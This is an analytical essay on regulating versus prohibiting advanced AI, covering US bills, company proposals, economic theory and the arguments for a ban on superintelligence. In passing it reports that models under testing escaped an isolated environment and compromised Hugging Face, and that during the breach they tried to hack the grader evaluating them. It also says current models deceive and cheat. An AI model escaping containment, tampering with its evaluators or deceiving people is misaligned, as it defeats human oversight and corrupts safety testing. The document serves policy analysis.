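# Regulating or Prohibiting Advanced AI: The Lessons of Tobacco, Arms and Finance

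## Bans, pauses, licences and other ways to govern a dangerous technology

Governments can control a dangerous technology by law in several ways, of which an outright ban is the most restrictive. A legislature can also make sellers pay for the harm they cause, tax a product, set standards for it, or forbid it to anyone without a licence. Since late 2025 lawmakers, companies and campaigners, many of them in the United States, have argued over which of these measures suit advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) cites a September 2026 poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast".

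People who want to regulate AI, keeping it lawful but subject to rules, often point to tobacco, arms and finance, which are dangerous industries that governments mostly control without banning. Some opponents reply that AI carries a different kind of risk and should be prohibited, meaning banned by law with no licence available. Others object to heavy rules of any sort, partly because they expect such rules to protect a few large developers from competition.

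### The technology and its risks

The dispute is mainly about frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability so far. Companies make them by training, an automated process that adjusts billions or trillions of numerical parameters, or weights, until the model performs well. Developers don't write the resulting behaviour line by line, so they can't debug it that way. This point matters a good deal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants development halted.

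The debate centres on three dangers. Criminals, terrorists or hostile states could use AI to attack computer systems or develop biological weapons. Developers could lose control of a system that pursues aims they never intended, which Scher and colleagues think could plausibly lead to human extinction. A government or company with the most capable systems could use them to concentrate power in its own hands, for instance through mass surveillance and propaganda. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, himself warns of misuse and loss of control in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

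A law has to identify the models it covers, and lawmakers have mostly done so with a compute threshold, the number of arithmetical operations used in training above which a rule applies. California's 2025 law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶ operations and counts later rounds of training as well as the original run, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar starts at 10²⁵, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban new training above 10²⁴, a hundredth of the Californian figure. By their estimates, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both fall below the two American thresholds, but the treaty would ban training any more models with that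 much computation.

Computation is a practical measure for regulators because developers can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do, and because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that are hard to hide. But better algorithms and data produce more capable models from the same computation, so increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed threshold. California's legislators recognised a version of this problem in findings that AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, which accept that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Sanders and Casar would have an official adjust their threshold every year.

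Superintelligence is harder to define. It generally means AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, but laws and campaigns define it differently, and the differences could decide what is legal. Scher and colleagues reserve the word for AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". An early summary of the American bill, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Models already on sale arguably meet that test. The bill as introduced covers AI that surpasses people in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. President Donald Trump has also told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence", as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs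 met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported. American official documents may therefore use the term for ordinary AI, such as a spam filter.

Lawmakers in particular worry about recursive self-improvement, a route to superintelligence in which AI systems are used to build more capable successors in a repeating cycle. Scher and colleagues fear that such a cycle could produce vastly superhuman AI within months or a few years, about as long as a legislature often spends on a single bill.

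### From liability to prohibition

The table runs from the lightest instrument to the heaviest.

| Instrument | What the law demands | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Whoever causes harm pays for it afterwards | A carmaker compensates a driver after faulty brakes cause a crash |
| Disclosure | Firms publish facts or report them to officials | Food companies print the ingredients on the packet |
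| Taxes | People pay the state extra to engage in the activity | Governments charge duty on spirits |
| Standards | A product meets fixed requirements | Building codes set the load that a floor must bear |
| Testing | Someone checks the product against a requirement | Most cars over three years old in Great Britain need a yearly roadworthiness test |
| Licensing | Nobody may act until an authority gives permission, case by case | A drug company needs federal approval to sell a new medicine in the United States |
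| Moratorium (pause) | Everyone stops until a set date or until stated conditions hold | In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling and to review the decision by 1990 |
| Prohibition | Everyone stops, and no licence is available | British law forbids the reproductive cloning of human beings |

This ordering by strictness is only rough, since a tax can be high enough to end a trade and a licensing office that approves every applicant restrains nobody. The tools also differ in when they apply. Liability leaves a company free to act and makes it pay for any harm afterwards, which works well for faulty brakes but badly for a disaster that costs more than the company owns. Licensing lets regulators decide before any harm occurs, but it also delays products that would have harmed no one.

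Members of the US Congress have proposed most of these instruments at once. The Florida public broadcaster WLRN surveyed their plans in September 2026 in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were revising a bill that would reportedly make AI companies legally responsible for mitigating the harms of their models. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards institute write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks without constant human supervision. The Frontier Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, relies on testing of developers by independent, federally licensed organisations. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of "imminent catastrophic risk". A bill on "kill switches"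 would require developers to keep the means of shutting their systems down. According to the Associated Press, mandatory incident reporting, a form of disclosure, is also among the leading ideas in Congress, but neither its account nor WLRN's includes a tax.

### When a licence amounts to a ban

A government can move from regulating a technology to prohibiting it without changing the law. Suppose a law lets an authority license superintelligent systems once a developer has proved them safe. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including regulators, knows how to make such systems reliably share human values. If they are right, an honest licensing authority would have to refuse every application, and the law would work as a ban.

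A moratorium can also resemble a ban. The Statement on Superintelligence, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, as well as strong public support. A restriction that ends when certain conditions are met is strictly a moratorium. But one signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause that campaigners had sought in 2023. Both descriptions are fair, because the conditions are demanding enough that the restriction might never end.

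Such a ban differs from a licence mostly in procedure. A company that wants a licence submits its own evidence, and an official has to answer. Under the Statement's conditions, no single company can apply, and no office has the job of declaring that a consensus exists. The evidence would have to persuade a whole scientific field and then the public. An exit condition also does not guarantee that a ban will end. The whaling pause is still in force more than thirty years after its review date.

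Actual proposals tend to combine bans, pauses and licences. The Sanders–Casar bill, as described in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced development, then require federal approval of each advanced system before deployment. The pause would last until a new federal department had its staff and rules, so a president could prolong it indefinitely by declining to fill the posts. The draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require official approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. The parties could change both thresholds.

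Companies that reject a general halt have proposed similar limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman accept a ceiling on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The ceiling would rise as safety methods improved, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. This resembles a licence, except that the companies would agree the standards among themselves. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* pointed out that the plan leaves open who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Amodei, by contrast, wants a law imposing a moratorium of 60 to 90 days, which would apply only to a developer's use of a much more capable model to build its successor.

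A proposal's label is therefore a poor guide to how strict it is. It is more useful to ask who can lift the restriction, on what evidence, and what happens if nobody acts.

### Development, release and use

A government can intervene when a company trains a model, when it releases the model to others, or when somebody uses it, so two equally severe laws can cover different activities. The draft treaty's ceiling on training regulates development, while a requirement for federal approval before deployment regulates release. Laws against hacking regulate use, and they apply whether or not the hacker has an AI system.

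American federal policy in 2026 leans heavily towards governing how AI is used. Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them more widely. It disclaims any authority for compulsory licensing of the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models, though Congress remains free to legislate for licences. The order also tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

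Brookings' *History’s message about regulating AI* makes a respectable historical argument for this approach. It holds that governments should regulate a technology's effects rather than the technology itself, as they did when they controlled railway rates and worker safety instead of tracks and switches. But the American railway safety law of 1893 did regulate the equipment itself, by making companies fit air brakes and automatic couplers. The essay also predates the present generation of models and assumes that thinking machines were not on the horizon.

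A check on AI models at release comes too late to prevent harm during testing, as events in summer 2026 showed. In July OpenAI disclosed that models under testing had escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* recounts that case and others involving Anthropic and Meta.

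Release matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run or alter them. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can block an abusive customer or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the parameters, it can do neither with copies that others have downloaded, and a shutdown order to the company would not affect those copies. The government has one chance to examine such a model before it is published, and after that it has to pursue individual users.

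Rules on development avoid that problem but require far more intrusion. Training takes place inside private data centres, some of them abroad, so these rules depend on verification, which means checking that another party is keeping to an agreement. They also restrict work whose eventual uses might have been harmless or very valuable.

### From October 2025 to December 2026

- 22 October 2025: the Future of Life Institute publishes the Statement on Superintelligence.
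- 11 December 2025: Trump signs the order in Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- March 2026: the White House proposes a legislative framework without new regulatory bodies, which AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with its voluntary scheme for early government access.
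- July 2026: members of the House introduce the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, and OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for slower development, with support from Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI.
- 14 September 2026: Trump calls the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", as WLRN reported.
- 23 September 2026: Sanders introduces his bill in the Senate, a day before Casar does so in the House.
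- 29 September 2026: six technology executives sign a voluntary safety accord at the White House.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
- 30 November 2026: OpenAI publishes its plan for movable limits, hours after Amodei outlines a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).
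- Early December 2026: a group called Irreplaceable starts a campaign to halt all frontier development, and Sanders promises in TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* to revive his bill in January.

By then the dispute had settled into three positions. Supporters of regulation, including Amodei and the sponsors of the Frontier Act, want development to continue under binding rules. Supporters of prohibition want the law to forbid superintelligence, and some, such as Irreplaceable, would stop all frontier development, at least temporarily. The third camp would rely on competition, voluntary commitments and existing law. Irreplaceable's director, speaking to the Associated Press, called it the "let it rip" camp. Trump, its most powerful ally, has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry.

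## The case for regulating AI instead of prohibiting it

Most supporters of regulation accept that advanced AI could do enormous harm, but they think prohibition is the wrong remedy. They argue that the technology has large benefits that a ban would forfeit, that a ban would also move development to places with less oversight, and that rules can lower the risk enough to make the benefits worth having.

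### The four premises

In his September essay, Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. OpenAI's leaders point to existing gains, such as faster scientific research and better defences against hackers. The larger promises are forecasts from people who sell AI, but supporters of prohibition seldom dispute that an AI under reliable human control could do a great deal of good.

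How much of this benefit a ban would forfeit depends on its scope. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave ordinary medical software on sale, so it would forfeit only the benefits superintelligence could add. A pause gives up less than a permanent ban because it only delays the benefits. But delay still harms people who need treatment sooner. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later.

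The third premise is that if law-abiding companies stop building AI, others will build it instead. Amodei argues that abstaining may simply put the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic's paper on the United States and China in 2028 also argues that democracies must lead, and says they have a substantial advantage in computing power. But a country that is well ahead can slow down and still lead. Amodei partly accepts this. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants tighter controls on exports to China so that American companies have room to work more carefully. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on.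 If so, the displacement argument is much weaker, at least while China remains behind.

The fourth premise is the most contested. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argues that the danger of building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

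### What economists say about bans, limits and taxes

Economists were comparing ways of controlling harmful activities long before the question arose for AI. Four of their results bear on the choice between regulating and prohibiting AI, though not all of them favour regulation.

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) explains why a government might regulate a risk instead of leaving it to the courts. Liability works better where firms know more than officials about the risks and where running a regulator is expensive, while regulation works better where the harm could exceed what a firm can pay or where the firm would probably escape a lawsuit. Frontier AI has features that favour each. Developers know far more about their models than any official does, but a large biological attack could bankrupt even the richest developer, and no lawsuit would be possible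 after human extinction. Shavell favoured using both, as does Amodei, who would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they had obeyed every safety rule.

If the government does regulate, it can put a price on the activity or limit its quantity. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compared the two for a regulator who must choose before knowing what compliance will cost. For small departures from the best outcome, the advantage of a price over a fixed quantity is approximately

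Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2(C″)²

Here σ² measures the uncertainty about marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises, and B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is normally negative. A fixed quantity is better than a tax when Δ is below zero, which happens when marginal benefit falls more steeply than marginal cost rises. Officials should use a limit where a small overshoot would be disastrous, because firms might respond to a tax less than expected.

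Advanced AI fits that description if the danger jumps once models pass some level of capability, so it makes sense that the industry mostly proposes tests and thresholds. Amodei has raised the idea of taxing AI companies, but to pay for income support if AI destroys jobs. Weitzman's result favours limits over taxes in such a case, but it doesn't establish how tight the limit should be, and a ban is also a limit on quantity, set at zero.

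Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Michael Grossman compared taxing a good with outlawing it in *The Market for Illegal Goods* (2006), using drugs as their main example. Enforcing a ban uses up resources because the state pays for police and courts, and sellers pay to avoid them. If buyers hardly cut back as the price rises, total spending on the illegal trade goes up. A tax on the legal product can reduce output more than the best enforcement policy would, even when some sellers go underground to avoid the tax. Where neither demand nor supply responds much to price, the economists found a ban worth enforcing only if the good's social value is negative, not just lower than its value to buyers.

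Advocates of regulation can draw a lot from this paper, but it makes an exception for goods with negative value, and people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone would put it in that category. Drugs are also a poor guide to the cost of enforcing a ban on AI, because small gangs can make and sell them, whereas frontier training depends on chips that are hard to hide.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman deal with AI more directly in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology raises productivity but may turn out to be dangerous, and some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster if no disaster occurs as society learns about the danger. Private firms move too fast because they don't bear all the damage they might cause. Surprisingly, if the possible damage is large and grows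 with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

Acemoglu and Lensman's economic model supports a middle course between a ban and a free market, but only for certain dangers. It describes a technology spreading through the economy, with society learning about it before most sectors adopt it. The model doesn't cover an AI system that escapes during testing, which could do its damage before any sector had adopted it.

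### A worked comparison

The choice between regulating and prohibiting can be put as an inequality. Regulation is better when

extra benefit > (risk under regulation − risk under prohibition) × harm

The extra benefit is the benefit that regulation preserves and a ban would lose. Each risk is the probability of disaster under that policy. The figures and units below are invented only to show how the argument works. The extra benefit is 10 in every row.

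| Invented case | Risk under regulation | Risk under prohibition | Harm | Extra expected harm from regulating | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ban works well | 2% | 0.5% | 1,000 | 15 | Prohibition |
| Evasion weakens the ban | 2% | 1.5% | 1,000 | 5 | Regulation |
| The ban works, but the rules are better | 1% | 0.5% | 1,000 | 5 | Regulation |
| Evasion weakens the ban, and the harm is far greater | 2% | 1.5% | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | Prohibition |
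| The ban backfires | 2% | 2.5% | 1,000,000 | −5,000 | Regulation |

In the first row, regulating preserves a benefit of 10 but adds 15 in expected harm compared with a ban, so prohibition is better. In the second, secret or foreign projects make the ban less effective, so the added harm drops to 5 and regulation is better, even though it is no safer than before. A supporter of regulation can therefore make the case by showing that such projects make bans less effective, without showing that rules work especially well.

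Each term depends on disputed facts. The extra benefit of regulation depends on how far medicine and economic growth would need the banned systems, and on how long a ban would last. The risk under regulation depends on whether testers can recognise a dangerous model. The risk under prohibition depends mostly on whether other countries would join a ban and whether inspectors could find hidden data centres.

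Estimates of the harm vary most of all. A draft law that preceded the Frontier Act defined a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In his September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet by hijacking computers, perhaps at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Scher and colleagues are worried about human extinction.

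Extinction changes the calculation. With a harm of 1,000, the two policies break even when their risks differ by one percentage point. With a harm of 1,000,000, they break even at a thousandth of a percentage point, and nobody can estimate the risks of AI nearly that precisely. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, the benefits no longer matter, and the better policy is whichever makes extinction less likely. The first two premises are then irrelevant. Someone who favours regulation has to argue that a ban would be no safer, or refuse to treat the harm as infinite.

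It is reasonable to refuse to treat the end of humanity as an infinite harm, because doing so would rule out any activity with the slightest chance of causing it, however useful, and people don't live by that rule. But a finite harm can still be large enough to outweigh any plausible benefit. Some benefits should also be counted as reductions in the risk of catastrophe under regulation, since AI might, for example, help to prevent a deadly pandemic. When the stakes are this high, the best argument for regulation is the third premise, displacement, which is strongest where a ban would leave the least careful developer in the lead.

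### From disclosure to the power to block

Amodei himself came to support binding rules late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 he expected serious dangers but could not tell what form they would take. Rules written then might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real risks. He cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information they need, and the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic therefore backed disclosure laws first.

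By June he thought the dangers were clear enough to justify stronger regulation. He proposed a system like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. A frontier model, like an airliner, would have to pass technical tests, and the government could block or reverse its release if it failed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that might speed up the other three. He acknowledged that the most powerful systems might, perhaps soon, resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, and would then need harsher measures.

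Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed detailed rules based on this comparison. They would cover a company that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The company would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days. An outside evaluator would examine the company's most capable models, read the unredacted risk report and publish a review of it. Because companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the better ones at random.

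The power to block a model is weaker than the comparison with aircraft implies. The FAA makes its own finding before it certifies a new type of airliner, but under one option Anthropic offered, the agency could not act on its own assessment of the danger. It could step in only after a listed problem, such as a missing report, an evaluator who had too little access, or a finding by the developer or the evaluator of significant catastrophic risk. It might also have to go to court. These limits guard against officials who would punish a company for political reasons, but if the developer and its evaluator both missed a danger, the agency could do nothing about it.

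OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), also from June, would give the government even less power. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, would have to test the most capable models before their public release, once it had enough experts. It could recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments". If it missed a deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded, and an outside auditor would check its compliance every year. Federal agencies could not use frontier systems that had not been evaluated.

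OpenAI's blueprint amounts to compulsory testing and disclosure without licensing. Companies would have some reason to comply, since few would want to publish a government warning and then ignore it, and federal purchasing matters to all of them. But the approach works worst against a developer that doesn't care about its reputation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also points out that the blueprint's duties have to be carried out in sequence, and that OpenAI did not state the early steps. An office cannot judge models reliably before it has agreed methods and people who can apply them.

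The two companies also disagreed about state law. OpenAI wanted its federal framework to override state laws on the same frontier risks. Anthropic would accept that only if Congress first passed a law at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework.

### The Frontier Act

The Frontier Act is the most developed attempt to put such ideas into American law. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026), the same as California's law and ten times Anthropic's figure.

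Under the FRONTIER Act, duties would increase with the size of the developer. A "large" developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months and earned more than $50 million, according to PolicyRisk, a service that tracks legislation. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $10 billion and $5 billion. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents, and large ones would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Only very large developers would have to retain a licensed verification organisation to keep checking whether their precautions were adequate. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day. A fixed maximum matters less to a company as it grows, so Anthropic's framework would tie penalties to worldwide revenue.

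According to BillTrack50, another legislative tracker, the commerce secretary's emergency power to suspend development would also cover release. That goes further than either company's June plan, neither of which let an official halt training. But the power would apply only to an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is present or impending. A model that might become dangerous in a year would probably not qualify, nor would one whose dangers nobody had yet noticed. The bill also does not require developers to get permission before they start development.

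Safety advocates received the bill fairly well. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, called it a "positive step" in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). As introduced, the bill would have barred states from adding their own obligations on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline, but not the full text, under which more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If the House does not pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce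 it.

### Amodei's five principles

By 30 November Amodei wanted more than he had asked for in June. In his September essay he had already called for slower progress, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because the breach of Hugging Face had shown him what a determined group of AI agents might do if it were more capable. His November essay proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

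The developer would assess the model's risks when training starts, when its own staff begin to use the model, and before release. It would also have to make serious incidents public. Earlier disclosure laws focused on models that companies sell, so they did less about damage during testing.

A government agency or a licensed outside organisation would then test the model. If it posed an unacceptable risk, officials could forbid its release. Under procedures set out in advance, they could also stop the company from training it further or using it internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The June plan covered only release.

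Throughout this time, independent evaluators would work inside the company with access much like its employees have, an idea Amodei borrows from banking supervision. In September he said they would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. An outside auditor who sees only the final model could miss a dangerous training method.

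The fourth principle is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to build its successor. This would give people time to study the new model, and the regulator could extend it. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. Its *When AI builds itself* accepts that AI able to build its own successors might bring enormous benefits to science and medicine as well as a greater risk of losing control. Amodei does not think models can do this yet but expects they could "in the near future", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported.

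With a 90-day wait, a company could still get through four generations of model in a year if training took no time, or six with a 60-day wait. Older models could keep helping with research in the meantime, and they already help a good deal. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI assistance. A company might also split one large advance into several that are too small to trigger the rule. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, judged the proposed periods too short and said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. He is probably right about the wait alone, but a regulator willing to extend it repeatedly could make it much stricter.

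Under Amodei's last principle, pacing, the law would set levels of capability and the safeguards required at each. If a model reached a level without the matching safeguards, officials could block its training or deployment. This is close to licensing, and it could become a ban in the same way.

Amodei nonetheless calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. Only the first reason has much to do with feasibility, and it applies to a pause that China does not join. In June, however, Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark, and its head of internal research, Marina Favaro, argued for a global agreement to pause or at least slow frontier development, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

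Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running commentary on AI at thezvi, would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part. If he would, Amodei's objection to a pause is about diplomacy, and if not, it depends entirely on the benefits of AI and his confidence that it can be developed safely.

### OpenAI's measure of intelligence

The movable ceiling that OpenAI's Altman and Brockman published the same day goes further than Amodei's plan in one respect. It would apply even if developers learned to give AI the right aims. Altman and Brockman reason that an AI vastly beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control.

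A limit on intelligence requires a way to measure it, and they suggest using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing evenly among ten possibilities, so a lower score is better. Perplexity takes little computing power to calculate and gives companies a single number to track over time. But scores depend on the text used and on how each developer divides it into fragments. Further training can also make a model much better at hacking without improving its perplexity. Using perplexity alone as a legal threshold would be risky.

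For the first threshold, they would mainly ask whether people can still monitor the model, because monitoring has become harder as capabilities have grown. This is a sensible place to start, since most other safeguards depend on monitoring. The plan's lack of an enforcement agency is harder to defend, because OpenAI had written in June that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules.

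| Plan | Who checks | What an official could stop | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | Independent evaluators, perhaps later a government agency | Release, after listed failures | Survive unless federal law is at least as strong |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | CAISI and outside auditors | Nothing | Federal law overrides those on frontier safety |
| Frontier Act, July | Federally licensed verifiers | Development or release, in an emergency | Overridden in part; stricter ones survive in the November outline |
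| Amodei's principles, November | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Training, internal use or release | Mostly survive |
| Altman and Brockman's post, November | Not specified | Nothing specified | Not addressed |

### Whether careful practice is enough

Mowshowitz supports much of what Amodei wants, including outside audits, continued liability and room for stricter state laws. But he objects that Amodei has to believe "operational excellence", with moderate caution, can reduce the risks of AI to an acceptable level, and asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Anthropic could build superintelligence safely, or of how it would discover that it couldn't.

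He also doubts that the individual rules would bind a company determined to evade them. A developer could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. Tests achieve nothing unless somebody has to act on the results. He writes that even the embedded evaluators have received less than full access so far, because companies have trade secrets to protect.

Amodei had already answered this in the essay Mowshowitz was replying to. He argued that the risk depends on what developers do, and that they can train models more carefully, learn to inspect their inner workings and hold back those that seem dangerous. Well-built AI can also help defend against badly built AI, and Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe development was impossible. In his September essay, he adds that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to show the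 behaviour that worries people now. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can now study this behaviour, and he thinks an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the danger.

The argument from timing is the better one, because it explains what a slowdown is for. The rest of the case shows that care makes AI safer, which hardly anyone denies, but not that the safest available way of building superintelligence is safe enough. Aviation regulators can rely on lessons from decades of crashes, which killed hundreds of people at a time but left investigators able to learn from them. That method would not work for superintelligence if the first serious failure left nobody able to investigate it. Amodei would reply that developers are already learning the necessary lessons from weaker models. Whether those lessons will hold for much stronger systems is an open scientific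 question.

Anthropic's plans for limiting the damage if safeguards fail are also weakest for the greatest danger, loss of control over AI. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends early-warning systems and stockpiles of protective equipment against biological attacks, and more secure software against hackers, but acknowledges that such preparations for loss of control are "less developed".

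Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project take the objection further. They argue, Common Dreams reports, that judging models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell what dangers a model will pose. Official approval could then make a reckless company look safe. This objection applies directly to Amodei's second and fifth principles, which would transfer the decision to stop from the company to officials. Those officials would have to rely on tests, which models sometimes tamper with. During the Hugging Face breach, by Amodei's account, the agents tried to hack the grader evaluating them.

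## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

Supporters of prohibition mostly accept that tests and inspectors make AI safer. But they argue that regulators improve their rules by studying failures, and a loss of control over superintelligence might leave no one alive to study it. No one has yet shown how to keep such a system under control, so supporters want the law to ban building one until someone does. Most would apply this ban only to superintelligence and regulate other AI much as governments regulate medicines and aircraft.

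### Why there might be no second attempt

Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued for prohibiting superintelligence in a 2025 podcast debate, Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Many people died in early cars, and governments gradually introduced seat belts, traffic lights and speed limits. Tegmark accepts that method for cars, and for fire before them, but he thinks technology eventually becomes so powerful that one mistake is too many. Hydrogen bombs reached that point long ago, which is why nobody is allowed to buy one and pay for the damage later. He considers superintelligence much more dangerous than the bomb, noting that even a nuclear war with Russia, on the worst estimate he cited, would leave about 3 million Americans alive.

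Scher and colleagues make a similar distinction. AI could help to start a war, spread a man-made disease or put millions out of work, but they think humanity would probably survive all of these, and the survivors could change the rules. If an AI permanently took power from people, nobody could change them.

Irreversible risks also add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation of superintelligent system carried a 2% chance of permanent loss of control. The chance of getting through twenty generations safely would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. An official who approved each generation as tolerably safe would have accepted a one-in-three chance of disaster overall. Amodei would object that the risk falls as developers learn. If it halved with every generation, the total would stay below 4%, but the risk would have to start low and keep falling fast.

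One reason to wait is that a government can lift a ban that proves unnecessary, but nobody can reverse extinction. However, waiting can also do permanent harm, since patients may die before a cure arrives, and some bans outlast the reasons for them. The argument therefore works only if going ahead puts vastly more at stake than waiting does, which is true if extinction is a real possibility and doubtful otherwise.

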